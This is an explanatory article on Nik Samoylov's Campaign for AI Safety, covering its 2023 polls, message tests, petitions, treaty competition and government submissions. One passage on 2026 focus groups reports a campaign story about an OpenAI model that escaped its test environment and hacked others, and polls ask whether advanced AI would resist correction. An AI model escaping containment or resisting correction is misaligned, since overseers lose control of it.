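# Nik Samoylov and the Campaign for AI Safety: Polls and Petitions for an AI Moratorium

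## Who Nik Samoylov is and how the campaign began

The Campaign for AI Safety was a small not-for-profit association that the market researcher Nik Samoylov founded in Australia in 2023. It set out to warn the public that advanced AI could cause human extinction and to win a moratorium on developing it. The campaign ran opinion polls, tested the wording of warnings, bought adverts, petitioned parliaments and wrote submissions to government inquiries. Most public information about its inner workings comes from its newsletters, which it emailed to subscribers and reposted on internet forums.

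An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover. *Submission to the NSW inquiry into AI* (Hockings, 2023) gives the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which covers anything that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. A permanent collapse of society would therefore qualify even if people survived it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In the spring of 2023 that was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. An AI moratorium is a legally enforced halt to developing more capable AI, either indefinitely or until developers meet some condition. *Go Mobilize*, an analysis of what AI protesters could learn from the European protests against genetically modified crops, describes the campaign's aim as a moratorium on models more powerful than GPT-4.

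Samoylov's background is in market research. Conjointly, an online research company headquartered in Australia, lists him as its founder. It started in 2016 with a simple tool for conjoint analysis, a technique in which respondents choose between versions of a product to show how much each feature, or the price, matters to them. It has since grown into a general survey platform that has been used for more than 10,000 projects. Samoylov had earlier been a consultant at Bain & Company, according to Startup Daily's *Online platform Conjoint.ly is looking to automate conjoint analysis in market research* (2017), and the notes to a podcast episode by Impact Pricing (2019) credit him with first-class honours in marketing from the Australian National University. This work did not concern AI risk, but it taught him how to find out which of several messages an audience responds to, a skill he used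 within weeks of starting the campaign.

### Spring 2023 and the launch post

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Timeline of AI safety* treats the letter as the start of a rise in calls to pause AI development or shut it down. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who had long argued that AI smarter than people would probably kill everyone, wrote in *Time* that six months was far too little and that large training runs should stop indefinitely and worldwide. When a reporter raised his argument at a White House briefing, people in the room laughed. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, laughed too, according to the Center for AI Safety's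 *AI Safety Newsletter #9* (2023).

Samoylov took the laughter as a sign of how far public debate was from a sensible level of caution. He published his launch post, *Campaign for AI Safety*, on LessWrong, the discussion forum Yudkowsky founded, no later than 1 April 2023, when someone linked to it in a comment on another post. He wrote that he generally agreed with Yudkowsky and wanted a radical slowdown in AI capabilities, enormous spending on alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), and laws and treaties to keep the situation under control for as long as possible while researchers looked for a solution.

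Samoylov thought the obstacle was ignorance. "Democracy does not work in darkness," he wrote in *Campaign for AI Safety*, and he proposed a campaign to tell people about the dangers, the uncertainty and the ways they could help. He drew hope from the example of nuclear weapons, which few people laugh at now. The comparison is weaker than he suggested, because the public had seen what a nuclear bomb does to a city before most of the treaties came, whereas a campaign about extinction from AI has to persuade people of something nobody has witnessed. He also assumed that people who understood the danger would want what he wanted, which he later tested with polls.

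"So far, it's just me and my wife," Samoylov wrote of the campaign. He asked for help from people who worked in advertising, public relations, politics or law, or who could build a website or keep accounts. He also asked readers to share the post with worried people who did not read LessWrong. He admitted that he did not know how the campaign would run or which countries it should focus on. He thought his own contribution would be coordination.

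In the comments, he wrote that he had "lived happily" believing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, was nonsense, because he had seen one gimmick after another and little progress on anything general. His change of mind had come as "a rude shock a couple of weeks ago". He also went further than he had in the post, saying he was now firmly convinced that alignment would not be solved any time soon. He thought the best course was therefore to shut down progress on new capabilities indefinitely, and he could not see that happening without the force of law.

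This short argument depends mostly on its first step. Someone who expects researchers to solve alignment within a few years can treat law as a way to buy time, which is roughly the position of the original post, but without that expectation there is no obvious date for lifting the ban. Samoylov offered no technical case for his pessimism about alignment, and his readers did not ask for one. They argued about whether he should be running a campaign at all.

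### What readers objected to

The first worry was haste. One commenter warned that a person who has just concluded that AI is a very big deal can feel obliged to act at once, and that a campaign done badly can cause serious harm. The commenter also mentioned the "unilateralist's curse". If twenty people could each take a risky public step alone, and nineteen judge it harmful, the step still happens when the twentieth, who is the most optimistic, takes it. The commenter recommended finding the people already working on the problem and coordinating with them.

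Samoylov thanked his critics and promised to consult. One commenter urged him not to let his firm opinion get in the way, citing Elon Musk as a warning. Musk, the commenter said, had acted before talking to anyone, and the result was OpenAI, which seemed to have sealed humanity's fate. Another reader replied that months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman had held a dinner to discuss starting it, and that the guests included Musk and the AI researchers Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Chris Olah. The reply was that it was sad nobody from MIRI had been there. The correction somewhat weakens the advice, because OpenAI's founders did talk to people who cared about safety and the commenter still regarded the outcome as a disaster. Consulting therefore helps only if one picks the right people, and nobody in the thread said how a newcomer should do that.

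One reader raised a more specific objection about who would end up in charge. If the campaign persuaded a government to fund alignment research, the reader asked, how would anyone make sure that the money reached alignment researchers and not people who had merely relabelled their work? The reader partly agreed with the demand that small groups of AI researchers must not make the critical decisions about safety, but would still trust researchers over politicians, who would most likely be clueless and care more about appearance than substance. This objection is central to Samoylov's plan because politicians would design any legally enforced halt. His only answer was that politics would "inevitably be at play". He accepted that a ban would involve politicians and did not try to show that they would draft a good one.

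Another reader was keen on organising but "not enthusiastic about campaigning for attention or advertising without a communicative goal". They feared the campaign would slip into ordinary political messaging and bring out people's worst habits in judging facts, but they claimed no authority and told Samoylov to try what he knew how to do. Someone else found it odd that the campaign's website listed no names.

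Samoylov also received support, including from one reader who thanked him and said that the moment called for an organisation with the single goal of a global moratorium on AGI development. He had not used the word "moratorium" in his post, but by the start of June he was using it freely. When the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised to look into existential risk from AI, the Campaign for AI Safety congratulated those responsible and added, "Now, let's go all the way to a moratorium!"

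### The dispute over mass outreach

The argument about haste resumed more sharply later that spring, when a supporter copied one of the campaign's newsletters to LessWrong and to the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, many of whom work on AI risk. In a preface, the supporter wrote that the question of whether anyone should be doing mass outreach on AI safety "is over. It is happening."

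One forum member called this a very hostile statement and denied that the question was over. The member wrote that policy and advocacy are complicated, and that there was a decent chance people would accidentally do significant harm to future efforts. This member had also spoken to Samoylov, thought some of his work was great, and was most excited about his plan to test different narratives on the public. The complaint was mainly about the preface, which Samoylov had not written.

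An advocate of a pause answered that the situation was desperate and that "analysis paralysis" could be lethal. The advocate asked what future efforts the critic had in mind, since there were perhaps only a few months left to get a pause in place if humanity was to have a 90 per cent chance of survival. People on LessWrong objected to the logic, arguing that people who have started something can stop. Even if they couldn't, the objection went, others would still have to decide whether to put more money and time into it, and an irreversible decision is still worth judging, if only to reason better next time.

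The LessWrong commenters were right to object to the preface, because the fact that outreach is under way does not show that it is wise. Neither side gave evidence on the larger question. The critic described no case of clumsy advocacy closing off a policy, and the advocate did not explain where the few months or the 90 per cent came from. No pause followed in the months that the advocate considered so important. In September the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) welcomed a "profound shift" in AI policy but regretted that none of the legislation then proposed would prevent or delay superintelligent AI.

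In October an outside critic, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, attacked the campaign. According to Ben's Bites, a newsletter about AI, she argued that groups such as the Campaign for AI Safety were testing messages to spread fear and restrict AI, in what amounted to an "AI panic campaign". The forum critics had worried that outreach would be clumsy, and the testing she objected to had reassured one of them. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) replied that she had cherry-picked screenshots from its website to fit a contrived story, and added that more people had heard of it thanks to her.

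### People, legal form and money

By summer Samoylov and his wife had help, though the newsletters mention helpers only in passing and do not state who, if anyone, was paid a wage. In its early June update, the first that Samoylov posted to the Effective Altruism Forum himself, the Campaign for AI Safety thanked Sue Anne Wong and Miles Tidmarsh for a submission to Britain's competition regulator, Dee Kathuria for designing billboards, and Nayanika Kundu for promoting a student competition. Around the end of August, the campaign also credited Wong with its submission to a South Australian parliamentary committee.

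Jolyn Khoo's role is less clear. Readers of the August and October forum updates thanked her and Samoylov together. Samoylov had signed the June update and written of "my petition", but by August the updates carried only the organisation's name and referred to him in the third person. Khoo may well have been writing or posting them by then. The polling company Roy Morgan called Samoylov the campaign's "coordinator".

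The only evidence of the campaign's legal form is its own description of itself. Campaign for AI Safety's *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), a submission to a state parliamentary inquiry on 2 July, describes the campaign as a not-for-profit association with members from around the world and no ties to any political group. Campaign for AI Safety's *Submission* (2023), made to the same inquiry in October, adds that it was established in Australia. Neither description establishes whether it was an incorporated association, which under Australian law is a legal person separate from its members. The campaign also changed its demand from stopping the advancement of "AI capabilities" in July to stopping that of "certain AI capabilities" in October, which is narrower and perhaps easier to put to a state parliament.

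Donations and member subscriptions funded the campaign. In spring 2023, Samoylov reported that its account held $2,073.24, without specifying the currency, and said that the campaign cost more than that per week to run. If he meant this literally, someone must have been adding money to the account, but he did not name anyone.

At the end of the Australian financial year, 30 June 2023, the account held AUD 37.33. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported this figure in an update sent between 31 July, when the Australian parliament received Samoylov's petition, and 11 August, the date of a protest it listed as upcoming. Only paying members could see the full accounts, so the public figures are two bank balances, with no record of income or spending between them. Within weeks of reporting such a small balance, the campaign announced that it had commissioned a poll of Australians from Roy Morgan,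 but it did not say what the poll cost or who paid for it.

### Radio and billboards

The campaign spent some of its limited money on adverts. It first tested a radio advert in Cairns, a city in the far north of Queensland, where Star 102.7 FM and 4CA 846 AM ran it for a month in spring 2023. Samoylov asked subscribers for their opinion of it and said he had learned one lesson so far, that the script had to mention artificial intelligence in several places because some listeners tune in halfway through. He was also testing billboard designs in surveys before paying to display them.

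In early June the campaign put up "fresh" billboards, for the time being only in San Francisco, which Kathuria wrote and laid out. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there, so even a few signs might be noticed by people who build frontier AI. Samoylov asked for donations to reach more people in more cities. The adverts seem to have lapsed by the August update, in which the campaign reported a bank balance of AUD 37.33 and promised that targeted billboards and audio adverts would be "back on" in the coming months.

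The campaign used billboards again in London. From September 2023 it appealed for money to advertise ahead of the international summit on AI safety that the British government was to host at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In late October it reported a "small-scale" billboard campaign for a pause on AI scaling, the practice of making models more capable by training them with more data and computing power. It was still asking for donations to pay for the adverts, and it acknowledged that another group, Control AI, was campaigning on a larger scale in the city. The updates do not record how many billboards went up in either city, what they cost or how many people saw them.

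## What the polls and message tests measured

The campaign's best-documented research is a poll it commissioned from Roy Morgan. The company surveyed a cross-section of Australians aged 16 and over by text message from 9 to 11 August 2023, and 1,481 people answered. According to Roy Morgan's *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems* (2023), 57 per cent thought AI creates more problems than it solves, and 20 per cent believed it presents a risk of human extinction within two decades. The Campaign for AI Safety told its subscribers in September that Startup Daily, B&T, Women's Agenda and a few other outlets had covered the results.

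### The August 2023 poll

Roy Morgan asked three questions. The first was a split-sample question. Half the respondents had to agree or disagree that AI "creates more problems than it solves", and the other half that it "solves more problems than it creates". Pollsters do this because some people agree with almost any statement in a survey. That habit inflates pessimism in one half and optimism in the other, so the two errors roughly cancel out. Roy Morgan then asked people to explain their answer in their own words. The third question was whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades". Everyone got the same wording, so nothing offset the tendency to agree.

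The first question also had no option for people who thought the problems and benefits were about equal. They might well disagree with either wording, and would then count as pessimists or optimists depending on which text message they happened to receive. That pulls the result towards 50 per cent, so the 57 per cent may understate the share of pessimists among people who leaned one way or the other.

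A survey's margin of error is the range around an estimate that allows for chance in who was sampled, usually stated at 95 per cent confidence. For 1,481 people, it is about 2.5 points either way on the 57 per cent and 2 points on the 20 per cent. Weighting, which adjusts the answers to match the population, made a bigger difference. Of the 1,481 respondents, 903 (61 per cent) took the pessimistic side, so weighting must have lowered that share by about four points to reach 57 per cent.

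Women (62 per cent) were more likely than men (52 per cent) to think that AI creates more problems than it solves. About 65 per cent of people over 50 thought so, compared with 51 per cent of those under 35. Country people were slightly more sceptical than people in the capital cities. Views on extinction varied less, although 25 per cent of those aged 50 to 64 saw a risk. The 37 per cent in Tasmania has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, because only about one Australian in fifty lives there and a cross-section of this size would include around 30 Tasmanians.

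When the pessimists explained their view, they most often mentioned job losses, followed by the need for regulation and the potential for misuse. One compared AI to "nuclear technology, guns or knives", where the problem is how people use and regulate them. The optimists expected AI to improve society, or thought it beneficial if people used it correctly. None of the pessimists' explanations that Roy Morgan printed mentions extinction. The extinction figure came from a question that brought up the subject.

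### The missing question about a moratorium

Samoylov concluded from the poll that people wanted government regulation. He added that the Australian government had no time to delay regulating AI or "banning the development of dangerous AI". The poll gives some support to his conclusion about regulation, which was a common theme in the written answers, though Roy Morgan did not ask everyone about it. The poll does not show support for a ban, because no question mentioned a ban, a pause or a moratorium. Someone who thinks the job losses from AI will outweigh its benefits may still want Australia to go on developing it.

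Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had put the question to 2,444 American adults in an online poll that April and statistically adjusted the results to represent the US population. Respondents read that some technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause on certain kinds of AI research and that others disagreed. An estimated 51 per cent of the population supported a pause, 25 per cent opposed it and 20 per cent were neutral.

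Support depended heavily on the wording. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), updated until January 2024, lists similar questions that the pollsters Public First and YouGov asked in 2023, and one from the AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution about AI.

| Pollster, 2023 | Proposal | For (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March | "Banning new research into AI" | 24 | 48 |
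| YouGov, early April | Six-month pause, after a message in favour | 69 | 13 |
| YouGov, mid-April | Six-month pause | 58 | 23 |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Pause, after messages on both sides | 51 | 25 |
| AI Policy Institute with YouGov, July | "A legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research | 49 | 25 |

The policy in the July question comes closest to what Samoylov wanted, and just under half of voters backed it. Public First's proposal went further than his because it covered all new AI research, not only the most capable models. Twice as many people disliked it as liked it. An Australian poll in August 2023 could plausibly have found a majority for or against a moratorium, depending on how the question described the moratorium.

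More recent American polls have found higher support, again with wide variation. The Future of Life Institute, which itself campaigns for a halt, reported in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that 64 per cent of adults wanted an "immediate pause" on development. The poll questioned 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight different ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent (*The AI Safety Majority*).

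### Why one in five is not a probability

The Campaign for AI Safety told supporters that "every fifth Australian anticipates the risk of human extinction from AI within two decades". That is close to the poll question, but it is easy to read as saying that a fifth of Australians expect to die this way. The 20 per cent is the share of people willing to call the danger a risk, and it can't be converted into a chance of extinction. People who put that chance at one in a thousand or at nine in ten could all truthfully answer yes. Someone else who thinks it is one in a thousand might answer no because that seems too small to count. Even among respondents who thought AI solves more problems than it creates, 10 per cent said yes.

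Rethink Priorities avoided much of this ambiguity by offering a scale of likelihoods and asking about two periods. It estimated that 9 per cent of American adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 per cent within 50. The most common answer was "not at all likely". These figures suggest that many people who see a risk would not call it likely. They don't contradict Roy Morgan's figures, because the two polls were held in different countries and asked different questions about different periods.

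Asking for a number does not remove the problem either. AI Impacts lists two American polls from 2023 that did so. In Public First's March poll, respondents chose from six options for the risk of extinction from advanced AI in the next hundred years, and the median choice was 1 per cent. In Rethink Priorities' June poll, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 15 per cent. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in three months. More likely, most people had never settled on a figure, and the form of the question influenced their answers. Rethink Priorities itself worried about collecting "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot to answer a survey question.

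Its April poll also measured how concerned people were about AI. An estimated 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. Asked to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, 4 per cent chose AI and 42 per cent chose nuclear war. The support for a pause was somewhat encouraging for campaigners, but it came from people who were mostly thinking about other things.

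### The 2025 repeat

Roy Morgan asked 3,543 Australians aged 18 and over the same questions again from 2 to 4 October 2025. *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that 65 per cent said AI creates more problems than it solves, up from 57 per cent, and 25 per cent believed there was a risk of extinction within two decades, up from 20 per cent.

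The standard error helps show whether the rise from 20 to 25 per cent could be due to chance. It measures how much a percentage would typically vary from one random sample to another, and equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who said yes and n is the number of respondents.

- For 2023 it is √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 1,481), or 1.04 points.
- For 2025 it is √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 3,543), or 0.73 points.
- For the difference between the two it is √(1.04² + 0.73²), or 1.27 points.

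Multiplying the last figure by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of error of about 2.5 points on the difference, which is half the 5-point rise.

This calculation treats both surveys as simple random samples. Weighting usually makes a survey less precise than its size implies. If this design effect halved the effective size of both samples, the margin would grow to about 3.5 points, and the rise would still exceed it. The change in age range matters little. People aged 16 and 17 make up roughly 3 per cent of Australians over 15, so even if none of them had said yes in 2023, the figure for adults would have been below 21 per cent. The increase is therefore probably real, unless the kind of people who answer a pollster's text message changed between the surveys, which the margin of error does not cover.

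The increase does not seem to have come from people aged 50 to 64, 25 per cent of whom said yes both times. In 2025 the highest figure was 32 per cent, among those aged 25 to 34. Tasmania went from the most worried state to the least, at 15 per cent, as one would expect if its earlier result was largely noise.

Pessimists' reasons had also changed by 2025. They most often mentioned the loss of critical thinking and creativity (20 per cent), followed by inaccurate answers, environmental damage and misinformation. Job losses, the leading reason in 2023, came fifth at 14 per cent, and extinction was not among the top five. Roy Morgan also added a question about AI's effect on the respondent personally, and 61 per cent still gave the pessimistic answer. Roy Morgan again did not ask about a moratorium.

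A newer Australian survey shows how much the answer options matter. Talbot Mills Research surveyed 2,010 adults online from 20 to 28 January 2026 for Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026). Of these, 46 per cent thought the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, 33 per cent thought the opposite and 21 per cent were unsure. Roy Morgan's 65 per cent, from three months earlier, came from a differently worded question with no "unsure" option.

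Thirty-six per cent of respondents said Australia should regulate AI with strict rules even if they slow innovation, up from 28 per cent the previous August, while 53 per cent preferred a balanced approach. Including those in the second group who leaned towards strict rules when pressed, the total for strict rules was 69 per cent. The options did not include a halt. AI becoming conscious and escaping human control ranked 16th of 17 listed concerns, although 68 per cent were concerned about it. Before seeing any list, 10 per cent named loss of control or misaligned AI as the biggest risk, while 22 per cent named jobs.

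### The campaign's own surveys

The campaign also ran its own surveys, which are much less well documented. One was a "perception tracker" that asked people in the United States about existential risk in repeated waves, the second on 27 and 28 August 2023. The Campaign for AI Safety reported that the perception of existential risk had stayed steady, while more people seemed to agree that AGI would arrive soon and that advanced AI would be incorrigible, meaning it would resist human correction. No record of the sample size, question wording or percentages has been found. The steady result is at least believable, because AI Impacts lists a YouGov poll from the same days in which support for a six-month pause had barely changed since April.

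In October the Campaign for AI Safety announced an "AI perception check" in Taiwan but offered the results only to paid subscribers, and none of the findings are public. AI Impacts listed two of the campaign's 2023 surveys among a few polls whose quality it was uncertain about, noting that the campaign was an advocacy organisation.

Samoylov's main interest, though, was message testing, surveying people about alternative wordings or adverts to learn which ones they understand or find persuasive. In spring 2023 he told subscribers that this was his focus for the month. He wanted to write a handbook on how to communicate existential risk and call for a moratorium. Besides the billboard designs, he planned to test "narratives that can convince people" that a moratorium was necessary, and he invited readers to suggest their own. The numbers behind the billboard and narrative tests are also missing,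 and there is no sign that he finished the handbook.

The test with the fullest surviving description concerned the phrase "God-like AI". An earlier round had found that it was not well received, especially by older people. In early June the Campaign for AI Safety reported a second round, which compared the phrase with alternatives on how readily people agreed with each and how much concern each caused. "Uncontrollable AI" and "killer AI" caused more concern but won less agreement, while "superintelligent AI species" and a longer phrase comparing people to two-year-olds won more agreement but caused less concern. No phrase with a similar meaning did better on both measures, so the campaign kept "God-like AI" as a decent working term, particularly for younger audiences.

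It also reported that "godlike AI" outperformed "God-like AI". The spelling is unlikely to change many minds, and small effects need large samples to detect. A researcher would need roughly 1,570 people per version to have a good chance of detecting a five-point gap between two versions that each win over about half of respondents. Someone who compares many phrases with smaller samples will usually find a winner, but may find a different one next time. Without the sample sizes, nobody can tell whether the spelling result was due to chance.

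An advert also has to do more than raise concern and win agreement. In the forum post *Does anyone know who is testing AI Safety public outreach messaging?*, Yanni distinguished messages that catch attention from those that people remember and those that get people to act. Samoylov needed people to sign petitions and write to politicians, and a survey score for "killer AI" is weak evidence of whether it would get them to do that.

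### Whether the tests engineered fear

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, used these tests as the basis for much of her October 2023 attack on the campaign. Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy* summarised her two articles and warned that it was following her point of view. She argued that the campaign and another group, the Existential Risk Observatory, used surveys to find out what would best convince people that AI will cause human extinction, and then tailored the message by age, gender and politics. For example, she said "dangerous AI" worked better on Republicans and "superintelligent AI" on Democrats.

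Her account of the method was largely accurate. Samoylov had said openly that he was looking for narratives that convince people, and the campaign scored phrases by how much concern they caused. But political parties, charities and health departments all test messages on different groups, and finding the words an audience responds to is manipulative only if the words mislead. Samoylov believed that AI might kill everyone and was looking for a way to say so. The choice of "godlike AI" over "killer AI" also suggests that he didn't simply want the most frightening phrase. However, the campaign's stated reason was that people agreed less with "killer AI", and it did not discuss which description was more accurate.

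The campaign replied that she had cherry-picked screenshots, but it did not name a result she had misreported or left out. A better answer would have been to follow ordinary survey practice and publish the full questions, samples and results, as Roy Morgan and Rethink Priorities did for most of their surveys. In the same newsletter, the campaign offered its Taiwan findings only to people who paid.

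Weiss-Blatt made a broader case that December in Techdirt's *2023*, describing a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" that organisations in the effective altruism movement had funded with half a billion dollars. She did not name the Campaign for AI Safety there, and with its almost empty bank account, it would fit the description badly.

Extinction was also a poor choice of subject if the aim was to frighten people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a Seismic Foundation study, tested themes for communicating AI risk on 1,063 respondents. Jobs and children were the strongest themes, and existential risk was the weakest. The study argues that stronger themes are needed because, without large-scale public mobilisation, American policy will tend to favour the technology industry. The ranking fits the reasons Australians gave Roy Morgan and suggests that Samoylov was campaigning on the least promising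 theme.

Campaigners may not have to drop catastrophe altogether. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which American conservatives and liberals registered their reactions to messages on AI risk. The story that worked with men and women on both sides began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. This order is nearly the reverse of a campaign that opens with extinction. Focus groups are too small to show how many people would respond this way.

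A campaigner who followed this advice would be open to a stronger version of Weiss-Blatt's complaint. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. By that standard, Samoylov's tests of "godlike AI" were fairly honest, because the phrase described what he feared. A campaigner who worries mainly about extinction but talks about jobs because jobs test better would be less honest.

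## The petitions, the treaty competition and the submissions to governments

Samoylov believed that a halt to AI development would need the force of law, so the campaign also appealed to governments. In 2023 it promoted two parliamentary petitions, which ended with 69 signatures in Australia and 145 in Britain. Its competition for students to draft a moratorium treaty drew 43 entries, and it responded to six inquiries and consultations in three countries. No government is known to have adopted its proposal for a halt.

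### The Australian petition

Samoylov's petition to the Australian House of Representatives, number EN5163, was an e-petition, which people sign on the parliament's website under its rules. On 29 June the Campaign for AI Safety told supporters that the petition was "gaining momentum" with 53 signatures. It had 69 when it closed in July. The campaign's updates did not quote the petition's request, so it is unclear from them whether Samoylov asked for a full moratorium or something milder.

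The House received the petition on 31 July and referred it to Ed Husic, the industry and science minister. According to the Campaign for AI Safety, he had 90 days to respond, which gave him until 29 October.

Presenting a petition puts it on the parliament's official record but does not commit the House to a debate or a vote. The proceedings of the Australian House of Representatives (2023) for 13 November show how quickly this can happen. The chair of the Petitions Committee, Susan Templeman, presented three petitions and 67 ministerial replies together. She and a colleague then spoke about suspicious signatures on one of the petitions, and the House moved on to a bill about lobbying ten minutes after they had begun.

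When a petition is referred to a minister, the minister is asked to answer in writing. The minister does not have to agree with the petitioners or act on their request, and an answer does not indicate that the government is considering it. One of the 67 replies, for example, answered a petition to change the national anthem to "I Am Australian".

A petition also did not need many signatures to reach a minister. In August 2023 the committee was still surveying the public on whether to set a minimum, according to the Australian House of Representatives. More than 15,000 people responded, about 200 times as many as had signed EN5163.

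No reply from Husic is known. The committee's reports of 4 September and 13 November do not list one, although by November ministers had answered petitions with nearby numbers, including EN5159 and EN5169. He may still have replied, because the committee issued two other reports between those dates, and the November list covered replies received by 18 October, 11 days before his deadline.

The signature count is a poor measure of public opinion. Signing took only a name, an email address and a click on a confirmation link. Going by Roy Morgan's poll that August, millions of Australians saw some risk of extinction from AI, but hardly any of them can have known the petition existed.

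### Colbourn's petition in Britain

Greg Colbourn, another advocate of a pause, wrote the British petition, and the campaign publicised it. In *Seek a global moratorium on development of AI technology*, Colbourn (2023) asked the government to pursue a worldwide moratorium "until AI Safety/Alignment research catches up". He wrote that the pause should last until there was a consensus on how to align such systems to humanity. He did not say whose consensus would count, which matters because researchers disagree about whether alignment is possible.

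This was probably Colbourn's second attempt. He submitted this petition on 20 June, but the campaign had reported in early June that parliamentary staff were already reviewing one of his. repetition.me's archive entry *Invite impartial experts to brief parliament on existential risk from AI* (2023) records a petition, submitted on 27 May, that asked the prime minister to meet experts with no financial ties to AI companies and invite them to brief parliament. The UK Parliament rejected it on 2 June because politicians decide individually who briefs them. Neither site names the author, but much of the explanation matches Colbourn's word for word. The June petition was more careful, attributing to "some experts" the view that powerful AI systems were "already uncontrollable", which the rejected petition had stated as fact.

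The Campaign for AI Safety reported 36 signatures on his petition in July, 38 in early August, 40 around the end of that month and 48 in September. The petition closed on 28 December with 145, so two-thirds of the signatures came after the September update, in a period that included the Bletchley Park summit.

The British government responds to petitions that get 10,000 signatures, and parliament considers a debate at 100,000, according to the UK Parliament. Colbourn's petition got about a seventieth of the signatures needed for a response, so the government did not have to answer him. Samoylov's petition in Australia got less than half as many signatures as Colbourn's, but his request still went to a minister. Australia's rules were better for small campaigns, though they offered a letter at most.

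### The treaty competition

The campaign's most ambitious project was a competition to write the treaty it wanted. It announced the competition on LessWrong on 28 April 2023, in *Student competition for drafting a treaty on moratorium of large-scale AI capabilities* (2023). The brief took its inspiration from Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. Samoylov invited students of law, philosophy and related subjects to draft a treaty of no more than ten pages that would:

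- shut down the large clusters of chips on which developers train the most powerful models
- prohibit training any model, or combination of models, with more than 500 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns
- prohibit the use of quantum computers in anything related to AI
- require countries to make developing AGI or superintelligence a crime
- create an international body to oversee the treaty, with effective means of enforcement
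- stay in force until there was universal agreement that resuming large-scale research was safe and ethical.

One reader pointed out that the draft treaty's parameter limit was below the size of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. The treaty would therefore have gone much further than a moratorium on models more powerful than GPT-4. Parameter count is also an imperfect guide to danger, because developers can make a small model more capable by training it on more or better data. A fixed limit could ban harmless systems and still let the most capable small ones improve.

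Another reader noticed that Yudkowsky's article did not mention quantum computers. The organisers answered that the article had inspired the brief, but they had not meant to copy a list from it.

The condition for ending the treaty was arguably its most drastic part. Lifting the ban would require universal agreement, which would give every country a veto. This fits Samoylov's expectation that alignment would remain unsolved for a long time. Any government that signed would have to accept that one rival could keep the ban in place forever, even after almost everyone else thought the danger had passed.

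The campaign also paid for *Advancing AI Safety* (2023), an article on the legal news site Above the Law that stated its demands more bluntly than its pitch to state parliaments did. The article said advances in AI capabilities "must be indefinitely stopped" by prohibiting research on general AI capabilities, monitoring certain computer chips and making fewer of them. The first reason it gave students for entering the treaty competition was "Survival of our species", followed by intellectual stimulation. Newsletters from two American student newspapers, *The Harvard Crimson* and *The Daily Californian*, also publicised the competition.

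The Campaign for AI Safety recruited six judges:

- John Zeleznikow, a law professor at La Trobe University
- Neville Rochow KC, a barrister and adjunct associate professor at the University of Adelaide
- Guzyal Hill, a senior lecturer at Charles Darwin University
- Jose-Miguel Bello Villarino, a research fellow at the University of Sydney
- Udomo Ali, a lawyer and researcher at the University of Benin in Nigeria
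- Raymond Sun, a technology lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills.

The judges were well placed to assess whether a draft was clear and legally sound. They also had to judge its effectiveness, which depends partly on engineering questions, such as whether inspectors could find a hidden cluster or learn how many parameters a company's model has. None of their listed positions was in computer hardware or arms control.

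Entries closed in July, and the results came out around the end of August, about a month late. Neil Arven F. Tiozon, Jayson B. Corregidor and Anna Czarina C. Lee won with a joint draft. Ketan Aggarwal came second and Kanishk Kumar Singh third. The Campaign for AI Safety published the entries free of copyright, but its announcement did not describe the winning draft's definition of the halt or its provisions for verifying compliance and punishing violations. The campaign had hoped that the winning treaty might become a blueprint for international governance, but no government is known to have used it.

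The prizes were AUD 4,000, AUD 1,000 and AUD 500. Two weeks before entries were due, the campaign had less than 1 per cent of the total in its bank account. The announcement of the winners did not mention the prize money. The campaign's submissions to New South Wales did not make its legal status clear, but both the brief and the Above the Law article describe it as an unincorporated association. Because it had no legal identity of its own, the individuals who promised the prizes would generally be liable for any debt.

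### Submissions and letters

The submissions gave the campaign a more direct route to officials than the petitions did, since the officials had asked for opinions on AI policy.

| Date in 2023 | Process | What the campaign sent |
|---|---|---|
| By early June | UK competition regulator's request for information on foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products use | A response |
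| 20 June | UK policy paper on "pro-innovation" AI regulation | A response |
| 2 July and October | New South Wales parliamentary inquiry | Two submissions |
| By early August | Australian discussion paper on safe and responsible AI | A main submission and a supplement on copyright |
| By about the end of August | South Australian parliamentary committee | A submission |
| September | Canadian code of practice for generative AI | A submission |

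The campaign also planned to answer an American request for comment and a United Nations review of AI governance, but there is no known record that it sent either response.

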